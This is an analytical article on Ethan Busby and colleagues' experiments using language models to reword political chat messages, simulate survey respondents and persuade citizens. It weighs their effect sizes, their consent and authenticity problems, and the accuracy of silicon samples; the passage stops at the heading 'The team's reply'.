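# Ethan Busby on AI in democratic discussion: rewording, simulating and persuading citizens

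## Busby's research and the standard behind it

Ethan Busby is a political psychologist at Brigham Young University (BYU) who studies extremism in democracies. Since 2022, he and a group of political and computer scientists have also published experiments with language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They have used the models to simulate people answering political surveys, to reword messages between political opponents, and to write arguments that might change people's minds.

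Whether any of this helps a democracy depends on what you want from political conversation. Busby and his colleagues want people to give opponents a fair hearing, whether or not anyone ends up agreeing. They take this standard from deliberative theory, the branch of political philosophy about how citizens should argue over the laws they share.

### Busby and his co-authors

Busby earned his doctorate at Northwestern University and taught at Clemson University before joining Brigham Young University (BYU). His BYU faculty page, *Ethan Busby*, lists racial extremism, partisan extremism and populism among his subjects, and his methods range from laboratory experiments to large datasets from Google and Twitter. He began using AI fairly recently. According to *Ethan Busby*, his profile on the website of SAIL, the lab he co-founded, he draws on political psychology to guide his work with AI and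 also uses AI to test theories from that field.

The lab is BYU's Social Science and AI Lab (SAIL), which says it studies the "constructive roles" of AI in civic engagement and democratic participation. Because that program looks for benefits, some of the evidence about harms should come from elsewhere. Still, the lab's current projects go beyond promoting AI. Alongside tools that coach people for divisive conversations, its members are studying how the gender, race and accent of an AI-generated voice affect listeners, and they have convened other political scientists to develop standards for checking research that uses language models.

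Busby wrote all the main papers with the same three colleagues. Lisa Argyle, the first author each time, is a political scientist who combines political psychology with computational methods. She has since moved from BYU to Purdue University. Joshua Gubler is a political psychologist at BYU who works on reducing prejudice, and David Wingate is a computer scientist there. Gubler and Busby worked together before they became interested in AI. In *Publications*, Gubler lists a 2019 article on populist rhetoric that the two wrote with Kirk Hawkins.

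Chris Bail, who holds posts in sociology, political science and public policy at Duke University, joined them for the experiment with reworded messages. In Duke Today's *Bridging Political Divides With Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Bail explained that it is very difficult to bring opponents together in person and find them a skilled mediator, so he and his co-authors wondered whether AI could do some of the mediator's nudging.

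Busby shares credit for the results with his coauthors. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) credits all seven authors with designing the research and four of them, including Busby, with writing the paper, so his individual contribution can't be separated out. His own statements come mostly from interviews and are much narrower in scope than the joint work.

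### Language models and conditioning

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of text from the text before it. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, write this as a conditional probability:

p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each x is a token, which is a word or part of a word. The formula gives the probability of each possible next token, given all the tokens so far. The program picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the calculation with the longer text. A few hundred repetitions produce a paragraph. Because each pick is partly random, the same opening can lead to different paragraphs.

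Researchers call supplying that opening "conditioning". In the paper's example, a model might give "home" a high probability and "bananas" a low one after the words "Can you come". If one word changes and the opening becomes "Can you eat", the order reverses, even though nobody has retrained or altered the model.

All three of the team's uses of AI depend on the text the researchers give the model. To simulate a survey respondent, they begin the prompt with a short first-person description of someone's politics, race, age and income. To reword a message, they supply the message and its conversation and ask for a version that, for example, restates the other person's point. To write a persuasive message, they tell the model which position to argue for and sometimes add facts about the reader.

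So a model does not have one fixed political voice. Argyle and colleagues treat this as an advantage. They argue that the model they studied contains many biases, toward and against different groups, and that the right opening text can select among them. But this is also a concern, because whoever writes the opening text has a great deal of control over the model's output. They can instruct the same program to acknowledge an opponent's concern or to win that opponent's vote.

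The early experiments used GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, and the persuasion experiments used its successor, GPT-4. Both are now well behind the best available models, so the team's results are a poor guide to the upper limit of what a language model can do in a political conversation.

### What democratic reciprocity asks of people

The team calls its standard democratic reciprocity, an idea from the political philosophers Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson. Because laws bind everyone, including the people who argued against them, Gutmann and Thompson (2004) conclude in *What Deliberative Democracy Means* that citizens and their representatives owe one another reasons for the laws they want to impose. Those reasons must be ones that free and equal people seeking fair terms of cooperation could accept. They must also be comprehensible to the people they are given to, which rules out appealing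 to divine revelation alone.

People often still disagree after they have given all their reasons. Abortion is the standard example, since it sets the value of life against the value of liberty, and even perfectly generous people would not all rank the two alike. The pair wrote in their earlier book that citizens should deliberate, "seeking moral agreement when they can, and maintaining mutual respect when they cannot," a line the interviewer reads out in *An Interview with Amy Gutmann* (Gutmann, 2001).

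Gutmann and Thompson recommend showing this respect through what they call an economy of moral disagreement. *The purpose of deliberative democracy, part 4* explains this as choosing the justification that rejects as little as possible of the opposing position. Their 2004 chapter applies the idea to the debate over same-sex unions at the time. The state would give same-sex and opposite-sex couples the same legal rights and leave religious associations free to withhold recognition. Some people on each side would still object, and would be free to do so.

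Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse*, made this measurable in a survey. They define democratic reciprocity as the willingness to let political opponents voice their opinions and argue for them in public as freely as one hopes to do oneself. Participants in their experiment on gun policy rated four statements, including "I respect the opinions of people who disagree with me on gun regulation."

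A person can endorse that statement and still oppose every gun law the other side has proposed, so reciprocity does not require agreement. It also differs from politeness, which concerns the wording of a message. A blunt message can respond to the other person's points more fully than a courteous one. The team treats politeness as one of several techniques that might help an opponent feel heard, and reciprocity as an attitude they hope will follow. They also accept that some scholars have good reason to worry about overemphasizing civility. Gutmann and Thompson acknowledge a related objection to their own theory, that informal norms about proper deliberation can exclude people even when no law does.

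Reciprocity also differs from liking the other party. Political scientists call hostility based on feelings about partisan groups affective polarization, and in principle someone can dislike Republicans or Democrats intensely and still insist that they be heard. In practice, the two are harder to separate. In the 2023 paper, the team describes reciprocity as a possible precursor to lower partisan animosity, and in the 2025 paper, Argyle and colleagues use it as a measure of prejudice toward a group. Someone who feels warmer toward opponents will probably score higher on the scale too.

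A bigger gap between the theory and the questionnaire is that Gutmann and Thompson are writing about how a society reaches binding decisions, which they explicitly distinguish from a talk show or an academic seminar. Two strangers who chat online about guns decide nothing. In its strongest form, reciprocity as the team describes it includes a sincere effort to engage with an opponent's reasons and an openness to persuasion or compromise. The four survey statements record an attitude necessary for deliberation, which is worth having, but they cannot show that anyone made that effort, so a rise in the score is not evidence that people deliberated.

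### Why changing minds is a separate goal

The tool was meant to support political conversation without changing anyone's politics. Busby told Nautilus, a science magazine, that this "was intentional", and added, "We wanted this to be about improving people's experiences with disagreement." The reasoning rests partly on earlier research, cited by Argyle and colleagues, in which conversations across political lines brought benefits without persuasion or agreement.

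The other part concerns manipulation. Suppose a company offered a tool that made arguments gentler, and its users drifted, without noticing, toward supporting stricter gun laws. Whoever controlled the tool's instructions could then influence public policy. The team tried to rule this out in the design. They defined success so that nobody's view of gun laws had to change, predicted before the experiment that the assistant would not change those views, and asked about them before and after the chat. Most promises about responsible AI can't be tested, but this design allows a test of one version of the manipulation charge.

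It does not rule out other versions. The team presents its approach as a way to use AI without pushing a political or social agenda, which is a little too strong. Gutmann and Thompson say that reciprocity is an explicitly moral principle, and a tool that increases it changes what people think about how politics should work. Many people would welcome that change, but someone who believes the other side wants to strip them of basic rights might not, and might have good reason.

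Gutmann and Thompson do not ask citizens to accommodate everything. They think a democracy should respond to a call to exclude Black people or Jews from associations by reaffirming nondiscrimination. The team likewise says that reciprocity does not mean condoning problematic ideas. But the team's survey statements refer to everyone who disagrees about gun regulation, without distinguishing a neighbor who wants looser permit rules from someone who threatens legislators. That distinction matters a great deal to a scholar of extremism, and a general score for respecting opponents does not capture it.

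### The three uses of AI and their risks

The team first studied simulated respondents, in 2022 and 2023, by giving GPT-3 the characteristics of real survey participants and comparing its answers with theirs. In October 2022 the team ran an experiment, published in 2023, in which people who disagreed about gun laws chatted online. In some pairs, an AI assistant suggested rewordings to one person before they sent a message. In 2025 the team reported two persuasion experiments, in which GPT-4 tried to change participants' minds about immigration and about the place of teachers' own political views in the classroom.

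Argyle and colleagues trace the fear of demagogues who manipulate mass opinion back to ancient Greece and the American founding. Language models now let one operator produce a separate argument for every voter. The persuasion experiments raise this concern most directly, but the owner of a rewording assistant could also manipulate people by changing its instructions.

With the assistant, the more distinctive risks are uniform speech and lost authenticity. If very many people accept suggestions from the same program, their messages may sound alike, and anger or regional turns of phrase could disappear first. A person who reads "I can see you care a lot about this issue" may feel understood by a partner who only clicked on the sentence. How much this matters is debatable, since people have always borrowed words from friends and speechwriters, and human mediators also tell people how to phrase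 things.

BYU's ethics board approved the experiment with the rewording assistant, and all the participants gave informed consent. A messaging company that built the same feature into its app might tell the sender about it but not the recipient. Simulated respondents raise a different question about consent, because the people whose characteristics go into the opening text agreed to answer a survey, which is not obviously the same as agreeing to be the template for an artificial voter.

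Political campaigns already misuse AI. In *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, Javaid (2026) reported for NPR that campaigns are using bots that imitate a candidate's way of speaking to exchange personalized text messages with voters. Campaigns have no reason to share the preference of Busby's team for leaving people's opinions unchanged.

The last risk, weakened democratic legitimacy, is the most abstract, but an example from Gutmann and Thompson makes it clearer. In the early 1990s, a commission in Oregon ranked several hundred medical conditions and treatments to decide what the state's health program for poor residents would pay for. It relied mainly on cost-benefit calculations and ranked capping a tooth well above an appendectomy. After a public outcry, the commission held community meetings and revised the list, and the legislature eventually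 found more money. Gutmann and Thompson think the meetings improved the policy. They also think the meetings were valuable in themselves, because officials were treating Oregonians as people they owed an explanation. The process still had a glaring defect, because the poor citizens whom the policy would affect most were absent.

With good enough simulated respondents, the commission might have foreseen the problem with the appendectomies. The simulation might even have produced plausible answers for the poor residents who were absent. But those residents would still have had no say, and an official with a convincing simulation would have had less reason to ask them.

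## An AI assistant that rewords political messages

In October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Busby's team tested whether software could make political arguments between strangers more respectful. *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) reports that 1,574 Americans took part in online chats about gun laws. People whose partner used the AI assistant felt better understood and became more willing to hear opponents out. These gains were small, and the team found no sign of them nearly three months later.

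### How the chats worked

Participants first said whether gun laws should be stricter, less strict or about the same as now. The software paired people who wanted stricter laws with people who gave either of the other answers, so some of the "opponents" wanted the laws to stay about the same. In about two-thirds of the pairs, picked at random, one person got the assistant, and the other pairs chatted without it.

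The assistant stepped in on every other turn, at the first message of more than four words, whether or not the message was rude. It sent GPT-3 the draft, the latest messages and some worked examples, and GPT-3 produced three alternatives. One restated the other person's point before making the user's own. Another validated the other person's view, acknowledging it without agreeing. The third only made the draft more polite. The user could send any of these, edit one, or keep the original.

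In an invented example, someone writes that every gun sale should require a background check, even a sale between friends. The user drafts the reply, "That's ridiculous. Criminals don't fill out forms, so you'd just be hassling people like me." The restating version might be, "It sounds like you want checks on every sale, including private ones. My worry is that criminals won't fill out the forms, so the checks would mostly burden people like me." The validating version might open with "I can see you want to keep people safe" and then make the same argument. The polite version might be, "I'm not sure that would work. Criminals don't fill out forms, so I think this would mostly inconvenience people like me."

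GPT-3's real rewordings were not always this faithful. *AI Chat Assistants can Improve Conversations about Divisive Topics* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the same study, prints a few examples. One original message said that mentally *unstable* people can usually get a gun as easily as anyone else. The validating version first agreed that such people should not have guns, which the original had not said, and then changed the argument by making the claim about mentally *stable* people.

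### What changed, and for whom

The assistant offered rewordings 2,742 times, and users accepted one on 1,798 of those occasions, or about two-thirds. Both counts may be double the true ones, since the paper also lists 899 original messages as replaced, exactly half of 1,798. The acceptance rate would be the same either way. Politeness was the most popular option, at 40 percent of acceptances, and the other two split the rest evenly.

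The partners, who saw only the finished messages, benefited most clearly. In chats long enough for at least one offer, they rated conversation quality 4 points higher on a 100-point scale than people in unaided chats did. They also scored 2.5 points higher on reciprocity, the willingness to give opponents a fair hearing, and about 6 points higher in chats long enough for four offers. Users of the assistant also scored higher on reciprocity, but they did not rate the conversation any better.

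The preprint reports results for each question in the quality score. Across all participants, partners scored 68 for feeling heard in chats with the assistant and 63 in unaided chats. The two groups scored the same on the question about stress. So the assistant seems to have helped people feel heard without making the argument less stressful.

As the team had predicted, the assistant did not change people's views on gun laws any more than an ordinary chat did. In the preprint, this test measures how much each person's views changed, but not in which direction. It would detect an assistant that made people's views more changeable, but it could miss one that shifted everyone's views slightly the same way without altering the total amount of change.

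Nearly three months later, 80 percent of the participants answered a follow-up survey, and the effects were gone. That isn't surprising after one short chat with a stranger. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment with a different design, in which 1,983 Americans talked with a chatbot that posed as a Democrat or a Republican. Hostility between the parties fell most when a supposed opponent turned out to agree with the participant, but nearly all the effects had also disappeared after a month or more.

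The 6-point figure needs more care than the others. Only 698 participants, or 44 percent, were in chats that reached the intended length of four offers. To estimate the effect of all four offers, the team compared partners in those chats with people in unaided chats of the same length. The comparison is fair only if the assistant didn't influence who stayed. If the suggestions annoyed short-tempered users and they quit, while similar people in unaided chats carried on, the long assisted chats would have a larger share of patient people. Their partners would then report nicer conversations even if the rewordings did nothing.

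The team checked for this problem and did not find it. Assisted and unaided chats had almost exactly the same average length, and the two groups stayed demographically similar as the chats went on. But Argyle and colleagues acknowledge in the preprint that the groups could still differ in unmeasured ways, and patience is an obvious possibility. The team also did not randomly assign people to receive one offer or four. People who stick with an argument may simply respond better to a courteous opponent, so the experiment is weak evidence for the team's suggestion that more exposure produces larger effects.

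The preprint also uses a second method, which keeps everyone in the comparison. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

gain at full dose = average gain among everyone assigned ÷ share who got the full dose

An average gain of 2.5 points would become 2.5 ÷ 0.44, or about 5.7. This assumes that people who saw fewer than four offers gained nothing. If they gained something, the calculation adds their gain to everyone else's, and the result is too high.

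The most cautious analysis counts everyone, however briefly they chatted. The preprint's version of that analysis found a 2-point improvement in attitudes toward opponents, too small to distinguish from chance. The preprint used a "divisiveness" score that included how warmly people felt toward opponents, while the published paper uses a four-question reciprocity score. The results were in the same direction, but the change of measure is a reason not to rely heavily on the exact size of the published gain.

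### Busby's case for the tool

Busby told Nautilus that people avoid political discussions partly "because they're not sure how it's going to go." If software can make those discussions go a little better, he argued, that is "something valuable in and of itself." He described the effects as similar in size to those in other conversation experiments, and pointed out that his team did not have to train people and keep them waiting by the phone. This is a good argument, because a 4-point improvement might justify a feature that costs almost nothing to run, even if it would hardly justify hiring a mediator for every chat.

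In the published results, only the partners of people using the assistant had a better experience in the chats. The magazine overstates this benefit by saying that both people did.

Busby also acknowledged a drawback to The Daily Universe, BYU's student newspaper. Because the team worked hard to keep GPT-3 from changing anyone's position, he said, "we didn't correct any misinformation people provided to each other." In an example from the team's instructions to GPT-3, an opponent of gun control says that gun ownership already requires registration, which is untrue in most of the United States. The sample polite rewording keeps the claim and adds "You probably didn't know" at the front, and a friendlier tone may well make a false statement more believable.

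### Authenticity and consent

When the assistant rewords a message, a partner who feels understood may be responding to the software rather than the person. Argyle and colleagues answer that users stayed in control because they could reject every suggestion, and they compare the assistant to a human moderator who offers advice before someone speaks.

Users rejected about a third of the offers, so they had a real choice, but the preprint records only nine edited suggestions. Users mostly picked a sentence from a menu, and it's hard to know how closely they read it. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, found something similar with newer models. They asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs on political questions and then to edit an AI version until it reflected their opinion. Writers changed the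 AI version only 23 percent of the time, yet they preferred it to their own in 63 percent of cases, and about half of those times they said it expressed their opinion better. People can sincerely mean words that a program wrote, but these writers also accepted changes of a kind they said they disliked, and in a follow-up study, warnings about those changes made no reliable difference.

This objection is weaker against validation than against restatement. A user who sends "I can see you care about this" has at least decided to be kind. But restating an opponent's argument is supposed to show that the listener understood it, and it works as a signal because it takes some attention. When GPT-3 writes the restatement, the partner gets the signal whether or not the user paid attention.

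The preprint contains some evidence that users learned from the suggested rewordings. In assisted chats, messages other than the accepted rewordings became less toxic, by an automated measure, after the assistant's first offer. Toxicity did not change significantly in unaided chats. However, few of the messages were very toxic to begin with, and a more pleasant tone does not necessarily mean better understanding.

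Consent is a separate problem, because one person chose the wording and it was meant to influence the other. According to the preprint, the researchers told everyone in the consent form that some participants might receive suggestions about their messages. Users then saw a short tutorial that their partners did not. Neither the form nor the tutorial mentioned AI, so partners agreed to a study in which the other person might get help, without knowing that a language model might have written the messages they read. That seems acceptable for a brief, low-risk experiment with ethics approval, but it would not be enough for a messaging app. The team's point about user control does not solve this problem, since it covers only the sender.

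In the preprint, the team wrote that transparency and public support would be essential if anyone deployed the tool widely. They also warned that people who knew about the tool and distrusted AI might resist it, and that it might work only on people who don't know AI is involved. The main text of the published paper leaves these warnings out.

Later research suggests they were right to worry. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarizes 13 preregistered experiments, with more than 3,000 participants, in which disclosing AI use lowered trust. It also cites evidence that trust falls when people think some texts come from AI and others do not, as they would in an app with an optional assistant. Research reviewed in *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) finds that recipients tend to see AI help as a sign of low effort and insincerity, which is a serious problem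 for a tool meant to convey sincere attention.

The penalty is not universal. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) cites a finding that trust drops less among people who like AI. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), machine-learning experts rated research summaries more highly when they knew AI was involved. One explanation is that they no longer had to guess whether AI had been used.

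When nobody mentions AI, its help can instead increase readers' trust in a writer. Röttger and colleagues gave readers 20 pence and let them entrust some of it to the writer of a paragraph. Readers entrusted about 1.6 pence more to writers of AI-assisted paragraphs. An operator who wants results therefore has a reason to hide the software. Repeating the gun chats with a visible label on half of the reworded messages would show how much of the benefit depends on secrecy.

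### Uniform speech

It is unclear from the team's text analysis whether a widely used assistant would make people sound alike. Accepted rewordings contained more hedging, positive emotion, agreement, acknowledgment and use of "I" than the messages they replaced, so the tone shifted in one direction. But when the team sorted messages by subject, they found the same spread of topics before and after rewording.

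Neither result measures how much speakers' messages differ from one another. A thousand people could each keep to their own topic and still all begin with "I hear what you're saying." The topic analysis is also too coarse to show that the rewording preserved a message's meaning. A claim about mentally unstable gun buyers and a claim about mentally stable ones would probably both count as messages about mental health.

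In an article from BYU, Gubler responds that AI can improve disagreement and that "we don't have to force everyone to have the same political views." That answers a worry about uniform opinions, but people with very different opinions can still end up expressing them in the same voice.

Research on other kinds of writing supports this concern. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) cites a study of 880,000 texts in which language models made the style more uniform but kept the core content. Röttger and colleagues found that readers who didn't know which paragraphs involved AI rated the AI-assisted ones as more alike on 22 of 29 traits. The writers of those paragraphs came across as friendlier, less angry and better educated. They also seemed more extreme, an effect that a tool for talking to opponents should avoid.

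That last result may not apply to the gun chats, because the models in the British study had no general instruction to soften anything. The uniformity probably applies, since GPT-3 worked from the same three templates for every user. The effect might be weaker there, because these distortions were about half as large when a model rewrote a person's full paragraph as when it wrote one from only a rating of agreement.

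*The Assistant Erased You* (2026) proposes a direct way to measure the loss. Researchers train a program to recognize each person's writing, then test it again after an assistant has reworded their messages:

loss of individual style = accuracy on original messages − accuracy on reworded messages

If the program could identify 80 percent of original messages and only 50 percent of reworded ones, the loss would be 30 percentage points. The gun chats are too short to train such a program well. But the team has released the anonymized text, so someone could at least check whether the accepted rewordings resemble one another more than the originals did.

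### Civility and power

Another objection is that respectful conversation is only a small part of politics. People mostly act through parties, unions, churches and campaign groups, which compete for power but also compromise, partly because they expect to face each other again after the next election. Two anonymous strangers have nothing to bargain with and no reason to expect another meeting. If that is how democracy works, a tool that improves their chat does not change how these groups compete or compromise.

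Conflict can also be useful. Hruschka and Appel (2026) cite an argument by Kreiss and McGregor that polarization can arise when marginalized groups assert their right to equal power. Asking everyone to soften their language burdens such a group more than it burdens people who are happy with things as they are.

In one of the team's worked examples for GPT-3, a supporter of gun control asks whether the other person is willing to make innocent children pay the price for their gun. In the polite version, the supporter says only that they are not willing to do so. The rewording removes the accusation, but it also removes a question that the gun owner would have had to answer.

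Argyle and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism. They say that caution about civility led them to define a good conversation as one in which people feel respected and understood. They also concede in the preprint that respect for opponents will not resolve political divisions by itself, though it may allow people to discuss them. This is a reasonable defense of the goal, but it fits less well with the tool, which offered a politer version of every message it intercepted, and users chose that version most often.

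The objection about power limits what the experiment can show about democracy, but it is not evidence that the assistant does harm. Harm seems most likely when one side has much more to lose and the software softens both sides' messages equally.

### From rewording to coaching

Busby's lab has since started trying to teach people the skills that the assistant supplied for them. BYU's *Artificial Intelligence and Improving Democratic Skills* describes an AI agent that coaches people in handling divisive discussions. A second agent lets them practice in a potentially heated argument without risking a real relationship, and helps evaluate what they have learned. The researchers also want to test whether the skills carry over into conversations with other people.

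This design avoids much of the trouble with authenticity and consent. People have to understand an opponent's point before they can restate it, and the opponent receives a message that a person wrote. Speech could still become more uniform if everyone learns the same stock phrases. People might also get good at satisfying the practice agent without getting better at talking to their relatives, so the test with real people matters most.

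Others are building similar tools. In *Constructive Disagreement* (2025), a video from the business school association AACSB, a developer describes chatbots that argue with students and then give them feedback. The students then practice with each other. *Squat Rack*, from the MIT Center for Constructive Communication, uses voice-based AI to help people practice difficult conversations.

A related experiment had mixed results. In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) had 527 Americans either argue with a chatbot or write an essay alone. People who defended their own views against the chatbot felt less hostile toward opponents afterward. Overall, though, the chatbot reduced hostility no more than the essay did, and people who defended their own side against it ended up less supportive of democratic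 norms than those who defended their side in an essay. Only 58 people wrote essays, so these comparisons are uncertain, but they are a reason to compare any AI coach with a simpler alternative before crediting the AI.

Busby's lab says on its project page that guided practice can build confidence and reduce conflict, but the page gives no data. A 2026 conference program lists a paper called *Productive Disagreement as a Skill*, whose subtitle refers to AI-supported training for political conversations, but it gives no results either. As of early December 2026, the team does not appear to have published results.

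## Simulated survey respondents

A few weeks before the gun-law chats, Busby, Argyle and their colleagues posted *Out of One, Many*, a paper on using GPT-3 to simulate American voters. In the paper, which *Political Analysis* published in 2023, they reported that the simulated voters' choices closely matched those of real survey participants. Other researchers have since found large errors on questions where party loyalty doesn't determine people's answers, and these errors persist with newer models.

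### How a silicon sample works

Each prompt opens with a first-person description, which the team calls a backstory, based on one person's answers to a real survey. A typical backstory begins, "Ideologically, I describe myself as conservative. Politically, I am a strong Republican." The prompt ends partway through a sentence, such as one listing four words that describe Democrats, and GPT-3 completes it. For one version of this backstory, about a young, upper-class person, GPT-3 produced "Liberal," "Socialist," "Communist" and "Atheist." Repeating this for every participant produces a silicon sample, with one simulated respondent for each real one.

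Using real people's backstories corrects for a skew in GPT-3's training text, since the people who write online are not a cross-section of the country. In its simplest form, the correction is:

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) P(B)

V is a vote and B is a backstory. P(V | B) is the probability that GPT-3 assigns to the vote given the backstory, P(B) is the share of the real population that fits the backstory, and the sum is over all backstories.

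Suppose the model gives churchgoers a 70 percent chance of voting Republican and everyone else a 30 percent chance. If churchgoers make up 20 percent of the people in the training text, the uncorrected estimate of the Republican vote is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8, or 38 percent. If they make up half of the real electorate, the corrected estimate is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 50 percent. But the formula corrects only the mix of people. If 60 percent of churchgoers really vote Republican, the true total is 45 percent, and simulating more churchgoers won't lower the estimate from 50 percent.

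So everything depends on whether the model has each group right. The team calls this algorithmic fidelity: how closely the links between ideas, attitudes and social background in the model's output match those in human groups. They set four criteria for it:

- Social science Turing test: people can't tell the generated answers from human ones.
- Backward continuity: a reader can infer key facts about the backstory from the answer.
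- Forward continuity: the answer follows naturally from the backstory in form, tone and content.
- Pattern correspondence: the answers show the same relationships between ideas, demographics and behavior as human data.

The team set no numerical thresholds because, they argued, the right statistic depends on the data. Instead, they asked for repeated support across many surveys and groups. That is reasonable for a first paper, but it makes the criteria hard to fail.

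### What GPT-3 got right

In the first of three studies, 2,873 hired judges read four-word descriptions of Democrats and Republicans written by survey participants or GPT-3. They thought 61.7 percent of the human lists and 61.2 percent of GPT-3's lists were written by humans, a difference well within chance. They also guessed the writer's party from both kinds of list far more often than the one in three expected by chance, though they did about 7 percentage points better with the human lists. The test was fairly easy to pass because four words give a judge little information.

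The second study used the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey of voters. The team gave GPT-3 up to ten facts about each person and recorded how likely it was to complete "In 2016, I voted for" with the Republican's name or the Democrat's. When comparing individual votes, the team counted a probability above 50 percent for the Republican as a Republican vote.

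| Election | Republican share, GPT-3 | Republican share, ANES | Correlation, everyone | Correlation, pure independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 0.391 | 0.404 | 0.90 | 0.31 |
| 2016 | 0.432 | 0.477 | 0.92 | 0.41 |
| 2020 | 0.472 | 0.412 | 0.94 | 0.02 |

A correlation of 1 means that GPT-3's votes match the real ones perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated. The 2020 result is the most impressive, because GPT-3's training text ended in 2019 and could not have contained the outcome. But 2020 also had the largest error in the total. GPT-3 was very good at telling Trump voters from Biden voters, yet it overstated Trump's share by 6 points, which is a large error for a poll.

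In the third study, the team gave GPT-3 a person's answers to eleven ANES questions and asked for the twelfth. They then measured how strongly each pair of answers was associated, using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1. GPT-3's associations were weaker than the human ones by 0.026 on average, a correspondence that Argyle and colleagues call "stunning." Some individual associations were much further off. Among real respondents, the association between ideology and churchgoing was 0.28, but it was only 0.07 when GPT-3 had to supply the churchgoing answer. GPT-3 also overstated the association between churchgoing and talking about politics, at 0.18 compared with 0.01 among real respondents.

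### How much of the vote result is just party

The backstories in the voting study included each person's party and ideology, which make a strong partisan's vote easy to guess. GPT-3 matched the votes of 97 percent of strong partisans in 2020. Among pure independents, who lean toward neither party, it matched 53 percent, about the same as chance.

The team tested this by deleting items from the 2016 backstories. Party was the most useful item, and ideology could partly substitute for it. No single item accounted for all of GPT-3's accuracy, and even without party and ideology, the remaining eight items together predicted better than any single item. So GPT-3 was combining several facts about a person, as the team argues. But adding a person's state or interest in politics made the predictions slightly worse.

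The study doesn't compare GPT-3 with a simpler model. An ordinary statistical model trained on the same survey answers might have predicted votes just as well. If so, GPT-3's success would be better evidence about American partisanship than about language models. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) includes such models for comparison and notes that most studies of silicon samples leave them out.

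The team defends the result for independents by arguing that they are hard for anyone to predict, because they are more conflicted about the two parties and less interested in politics. That's true, but pollsters most need to interview the people whose answers are hard to predict, since they can already guess how strong Republicans will vote.

### Too little variety

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence*, list several teams that got results conflicting with their own or measured something different. One of these teams, James Bisbee and colleagues, studied how much simulated answers vary in 2024. They gave ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo the profiles of 7,530 ANES participants and asked it to rate, from 0 to 100, how warmly each person felt toward groups such as Democrats, Muslims and immigrants.

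The simulated answers had overall averages close to the human ones, but they clustered too tightly. When the researchers estimated how feelings varied with traits such as age or race, 48 percent of the estimates based on ChatGPT's answers differed significantly from the human ones, and in about a third of those cases the relationship ran in the opposite direction. The same prompt also gave noticeably different results in July 2023 than in April, after OpenAI had updated the model.

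This undermines even the modest use that Busby's team recommended, which was to try out a study on simulated people before paying for real ones. The number of participants a study needs grows roughly with:

(spread of answers ÷ size of the difference)²

For a question about hostility between the parties, the human data had a spread of 31.4 points and a difference of 7.8, while ChatGPT's answers had a spread of 16.1 and a difference of 12.5. The number of people a study needs is proportional to the square of the ratio of spread to difference, which is about 16 for the human data and 1.7 for ChatGPT's answers. A researcher who planned the study from ChatGPT's answers would conclude that 33 people were enough, which is roughly a tenth of the number needed.

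The errors also vary by social group. *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates* compares attitude ratings of 50 identity groups from 193 people and five open models. The models rated groups such as Black, gay and transgender women more negatively than the people did, and White, heterosexual men more positively. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) cites earlier work finding that, in Singapore, simulation was most accurate for personas who were young, male, Chinese and Christian.

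Other simulations have been more accurate. *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research* (Lyman, Hepner and colleagues, 2025), which Busby co-wrote, cites a project in which GPT-4's simulated participants tracked the results of 476 experimental treatments with a correlation of 0.85. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* describes a system that predicted individuals' answers 85 percent as accurately as people repeat their own, but only after a two-hour interview with each person.

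### Tests on newer models

The most thorough recent test of simulated polling comes from Verasight, a company that sells surveys of real people and so has a stake in the result. Morris, Leff and Enns (2026), in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, report four experiments with successively newer OpenAI models. For the last, they tried to build the best simulated poll they could. They took 1,000 demographic profiles from Census data, used statistical models to predict each person's party, ideology and past vote, and had GPT-5.4 estimate how each person would answer 16 questions.

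The simulation missed by an average of 1.8 points per answer option on which party people would vote for in the 2026 congressional elections, and by 2.1 on approval of President Trump. A second real poll of the same size might differ from the first by about as much. The error was 11 points on a question about the federal budget and 12.8 on how much people had heard about the US strike in Venezuela, which happened after the model's training. The same pattern appeared in the 2022 study. Party, ideology and past vote account for over 95 percent of the variation in answers to the two questions the simulation got right, which pollsters already ask constantly.

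Increasing the sample from 500 simulated people to 5,000 reduced the average error only from 6.8 points to 6.7, for the reason the churchgoer example illustrates. Neither switching between GPT-5.4 and its smaller version nor combining GPT with Claude made much difference. GPT-5.4 is no longer OpenAI's newest model, so a stronger one may do better, but nothing in these experiments suggests that a better model alone will fix the problem.

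The averages also conceal larger errors within groups. The simulation missed by 13.8 points among Democrats and 11.7 among Republicans, because it portrayed each party as more evenly divided than it was. Suppose half of voters are churchgoers, and 80 percent of them vote Republican, compared with 20 percent of everyone else. A model that predicts 70 and 30 percent gets the total right, at 50 percent, but is 10 points wrong about both groups.

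GPT-5.4 may not be the only cause of this. Morris and colleagues predicted party, ideology and past vote with separate models, which could easily produce Democrats with Republican voting histories. They estimate that errors in these predicted traits account for about 3.6 of the 6.6 points of average error. Some of the model's apparent skill also came from the researchers, whose prompt specified how often people should answer "Don't know": 2 to 5 percent of the time on presidential approval and up to 35 percent on obscure policies.

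### The team's reply

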